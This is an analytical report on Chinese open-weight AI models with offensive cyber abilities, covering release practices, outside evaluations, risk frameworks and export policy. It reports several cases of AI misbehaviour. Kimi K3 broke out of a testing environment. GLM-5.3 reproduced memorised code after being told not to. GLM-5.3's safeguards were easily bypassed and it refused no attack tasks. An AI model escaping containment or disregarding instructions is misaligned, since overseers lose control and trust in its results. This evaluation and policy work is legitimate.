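A company without published criteria may still review its models carefully. Z.AI spent its two weeks on tests. Tencent, another large Chinese developer, reduced the hacking functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November, which it could hardly have done without first examining what the model could do. But outsiders don't know what result would have stopped either release, and a company can change an unpublished limit between models without anyone noticing. Meta's release of Llama 4 showed that published criteria don't prove a review was thorough.

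### The two weeks before GLM-5.3's weights

During the delay, Z.AI gave selected security partners access to GLM-5.3 in controlled environments and reserved its most sensitive exploit features for them. It also added safeguards meant to reject malicious requests while allowing defensive testing. It then published the weights under the permissive MIT licence. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts these temporary guardrails with the permanent ones at OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before they can use the models most capable of exploiting flaws.

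A short delay before release can have some lasting benefit for cybersecurity, because defenders can repair software before attackers get the model. Z.AI disclosed 2,436 flaws that its models had found in 269 open-source projects, and rated over 1,000 of them critical or high. Once people fix those flaws, a downloaded copy of GLM-5.3 is less useful for exploiting them. But two weeks is very little time for the maintainers of 269 projects to write fixes and for users to install them.

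The tiered access lasted only as long as the delay. Anyone with the weights can use whatever exploit ability the model has, unless Z.AI removed it from the public version, and outside tests suggest it did not. Z.AI acknowledged that it could not control how people modify or use the model after publication.

The model card, *GLM-5.3*, gives detailed results for hacking ability but reports no refusal rates and no tests of a maliciously fine-tuned copy. By Z.AI's own measurement, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which asks models to find known vulnerabilities, slightly ahead of the hosted Fable 5 at 83.8%. It did much less well at turning vulnerabilities into working attacks, solving 130 of the 869 tasks in another benchmark, ExploitGym, within six hours, while the two best American models in the comparison solved 247 and 293.

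The card also contains unusually good evidence about *f*, the factor by which further training multiplies a model's inherent risk. GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.2 share a base model, and Z.AI attributes every gain to post-training, which included practice on cyber tasks. GLM-5.2 solved 39 of the ExploitGym tasks in six hours, so further training more than tripled the score. Z.AI writes that the ability "developed faster than we expected".

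OpenAI, by contrast, found that training gpt-oss on hacking puzzles added almost nothing. Z.AI had more room to improve its model than most attackers would, and benchmark scores don't measure risk, so the true *f* for an outside group is probably lower than three. But OpenAI attributed most of gpt-oss's failures to weakness at long tasks, and Z.AI reports some of its largest gains on those tasks. A developer that fine-tunes its model only on hacking puzzles before release could miss the hacking ability that an attacker might gain by improving the model at long tasks.

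The same result casts doubt on a safeguard that other Chinese developers have adopted. If Tencent weakened Hy4 mainly by leaving out training in hacking, a skilled team that obtained the weights could do that training itself. Filtering the training data would be harder to undo, but it would also make the model somewhat less useful to defenders.

### What outside testers found

Most of the public evidence on the safety of these models comes from outsiders. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) have tested several of them, sometimes jointly.

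| Model | Tester | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Safeguards | Helps an agent develop exploits; blocks fewer sensitive biology questions than US models |
| Kimi K3 | CAISI and AISI | ExploitBench, building exploits in stages | 32% |
| Kimi K3 | CAISI and AISI | Simulated attack on a network, in 32 steps | Step 17 on average; GLM-5.2 reached step 11, leading US models 28.5 |
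| GLM-5.3 | Irregular, a security research firm | 13 multi-stage attack scenarios | Completed 3 at least once; refused no task |
| GLM-5.3 | Anthropic | Attacks on software vulnerabilities | Worked in 12% of attempts; Anthropic's Mythos, 14% |

Kimi K3 is the clearest case of a developer and its testers working to different timetables. Moonshot launched the model in mid-July 2026 and scheduled the weights for 27 July. *Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities Are Real* (Park, 2026) noted that this was four days after the two institutes published their assessment. CAISI found K3 ahead of GLM-5.2, until then the most cyber-capable open model. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, K3's safeguards did not block exploit development or offensive operations. The four days between the assessment and the planned release left little time to retrain the model and test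 it again.

From the network test, the institutes concluded that K3 could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" on its own, once someone had directed it and given it initial access. TechInformed adds that the later steps of the attack take longer and need more specialist knowledge. K3's 17 steps, though slightly more than half of the total, therefore represent less than half of the attack's difficulty.

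Estimates of how far GLM-5.3 trails the best hosted models vary considerably. Anthropic found it almost level with Mythos, which Anthropic considers too dangerous for general release. Irregular found it much further behind, since OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios in a separate assessment, although the scenarios were not identical. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports both results. One explanation is that Anthropic measured a single stage of an attack, while Irregular measured whole operations, where a model has more chances to fail. NIST's estimate that GLM-5.3 is about four months behind the leading US systems falls somewhere between the two.

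Several of these testers have an interest in the results. Anthropic sells hosted access, and CAISI belongs to a government that competes with China. However, none of the safeguard results favour the open models. Irregular saw no refusals, Anthropic bypassed GLM-5.3's protections with fairly simple techniques, and Z.AI published no figures that contradict these findings.

Irregular also found that GLM-5.3 reached correct answers by reproducing code from memory after being explicitly told not to. This makes any score on known problems harder to interpret. Z.AI removed version histories and restricted internet access so that the model could not look up CyberGym's answers, but these measures could not remove what it had memorised. GLM-5.3 may therefore be somewhat worse at finding new flaws than its CyberGym score suggests.

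There is less evidence on biology. In its assessment of GLM-5.2, CAISI tested whether prompts could get past the model's refusals, but not whether fine-tuning could remove them. It found the model possibly harder to jailbreak than other Chinese open models. Meta's tests of Kimi K3 may be more informative, because K3 did about as well on them as Muse Spark, which Meta had rated High in this area before safeguards. A company applying Meta's framework to K3 might well have reached the same rating, and would then have needed safeguards that work in a downloadable model.

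Published comparisons of DeepSeek V4 Pro mostly concern its abilities. In April 2026, CAISI placed the model's general abilities about eight months behind the frontier, while AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found a narrower gap in hacking. In 2025, CAISI had warned that security shortcomings in DeepSeek's earlier models could put application developers and consumers at risk.

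### The Chinese risk frameworks

The nearest Chinese counterpart to a company framework is the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, from the research institute Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI. They published the first version in July 2025 and version 2.0 a year later. The framework defines "red lines", outcomes nobody should accept, and "yellow lines", early warnings that should trigger stronger measures. The lines cover hacking, biological and chemical threats, large-scale manipulation and loss of control.

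The laboratory has also applied the framework. For *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), Concordia AI carried out the biological and chemical evaluations. The 2026 edition added 17 harder scenarios to its test of autonomous cyberattacks and introduced a method that pairs attacking and defending systems to repair vulnerabilities automatically. The framework is a recommendation, so DeepSeek and Moonshot decide for themselves whether to publish a model.

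Version 2.0 is written mainly for hosted models, and the guide by Tse and colleagues adapts it to open weights. Besides the green, yellow and red zones described earlier, the guide recommends retesting a model whenever its post-training or form of release changes. This recommendation would have covered GLM-5.3, which changed only in post-training. It resembles OpenAI's rule that releasing weights can call for a new assessment.

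The guide bases its recommended level of testing on how a model compares with the best closed models. Models ahead of them need the most intensive evaluation and an outside audit, models level with them need standardised tests, and models well below them need only a simplified evaluation. This saves effort where a release changes little, but it means the same capability gets less scrutiny as closed models improve. A model with GLM-5.3's hacking ability would need thorough testing now and much less once closed models were well ahead, even though it could attack a hospital network just as well.

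The guide leaves out loss of control because Tse and colleagues see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. They promise to add it if such evidence appears. They could now consider the case of Kimi K3, which has since broken out of one of AISI's testing environments, though it did not try to attack other companies' websites.

The guide rules out publishing the models in the first and second test cases because their fine-tuned copies exceed the limit. It could be read as either allowing or ruling out publication in the third, where an equally dangerous model is already public. Tse and colleagues consider the added risk minimal when a release only repeats what is cheap and accessible elsewhere, but the condition for their green zone applies to the remaining risk, not the added risk.

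GLM-5.3 is the guide's example of a staged release. By the guide's standard, Z.AI could move to full publication only if the risk from tampered copies was acceptable. Z.AI may have established that during its two weeks with partners, but the model card does not show it.

The government-backed AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which the standards committee TC260 published in September 2025, is broader and covers release in less detail. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes it as partly a response to the worldwide spread of open-source models, alongside older concerns such as AI-generated content and newer ones such as jobs. According to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, it gives technical recommendations for each stage of an AI system's life. For open models, according to Tse and colleagues, the committee wants developers and open-source communities to agree shared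 rules, tell users about risks and their own security duties, and specify prohibited uses. A developer could do all of this and still publish a model that helps with biological weapons. Tse and colleagues also cite a version 3.0, dated 14 September 2026.

China may adopt firmer rules on open releases. In a July 2026 speech, Xi Jinping called on countries to encourage open source and then, as Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, spoke about risk awareness and keeping AI secure and controllable. Some listeners took the call for open source as approval for unlimited releases. Chinese policy has long called for both development and security, and Webster thinks the government has not yet decided how to balance them for open weights. Homeland Security News Wire reports that the standards body has begun drafting rules on how companies release and reuse open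 models.

### Models that stayed closed or lost abilities

In autumn 2026 Alibaba released the latest version of its flagship Qwen model without weights, a marked change for one of the world's most downloaded families of open models. Ding and Anderson, in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, group the decision with moves by Tencent and Moonshot, which reduced the offensive cyber abilities of Hy4 and Kimi K3.1 Pro. Safety is a plausible motive for Alibaba, since hackers like models they can run on their own machines, but keeping its best model hosted also lets the company charge everyone who uses it.

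Tencent's reasons are easier to identify. Its chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, said in November that models' hacking ability, and soon their biological ability, would reach a point where they could do real harm. This is close to a capability threshold, though he did not specify a test or a number.

The companies were also reacting to the government. In October the Ministry of Commerce proposed an export ban on AI tools able to attack critical national infrastructure or government networks, or to threaten military targets. Models judged "world-leading" could also face limits on deployment abroad. If the ministry treats publishing weights as export, which seems hard to avoid because anyone abroad can download them, the ban would be the first Chinese rule to specify which abilities require a developer to keep a model closed. A developer that hosts its model could try to comply by refusing foreign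 customers, as Anthropic was ordered to do with Fable 5, but a developer that publishes the weights could not.

The ministry's aim differs from a safety framework's. An analyst quoted by Ding and Anderson thinks Beijing increasingly sees hacking ability as a strategic asset, and an export ban would deny it to foreign users without limiting its use inside China. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, reads the proposal as a signal that Beijing could stop the flow of open models, not a decision to do so.

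### The case for openness

Chinese developers justify open release partly by arguing that it helps defenders. "An open world cannot have only open attack surfaces," Z.AI wrote when it announced GLM-5.3, adding that the world also needs an open shield. The best example is Hugging Face, which used Z.AI's GLM-5.2 to investigate the breach described earlier. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body quoted in ITPro's *Should businesses consider using Chinese AI models?*, concluded more generally that organisations without a tested open model to fall back on are at a disadvantage during an attack.

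The lesson supports having some capable open model available. It gives weaker support for publishing each new model immediately, since Hugging Face managed with GLM-5.2, and a vetted-access programme can also serve defenders if it admits them quickly. Attackers use open models too. CrowdStrike, a security company, reported in October that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries.

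Price and independence matter at least as much to most users. One security specialist told ITPro that the Chinese models cost 60% to 90% less to run. The Straits Times' *As the US ups the stakes on AI* describes their appeal to developing countries that want control over their own systems, and China's promise to provide AI as an international public good. Tse and colleagues note that open weights let outsiders check a developer's claims, which is how several of the findings above came about. The developers also have a commercial reason, as ITPro reports that Chinese laboratories have put market share ahead of revenue in the near term.

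American critics see the same strategy as a threat. In a joint report, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that China uses state policy and capital to spread open weights so that other countries become dependent on them, and that it has begun to make money from this. Rakuten AI 3.0, launched with public funding as Japan's largest model, turned out to be built on DeepSeek V3, so the dependence is real. A country can keep using a model it has downloaded whatever Beijing decides, but Beijing could withhold the next version and any fixes.
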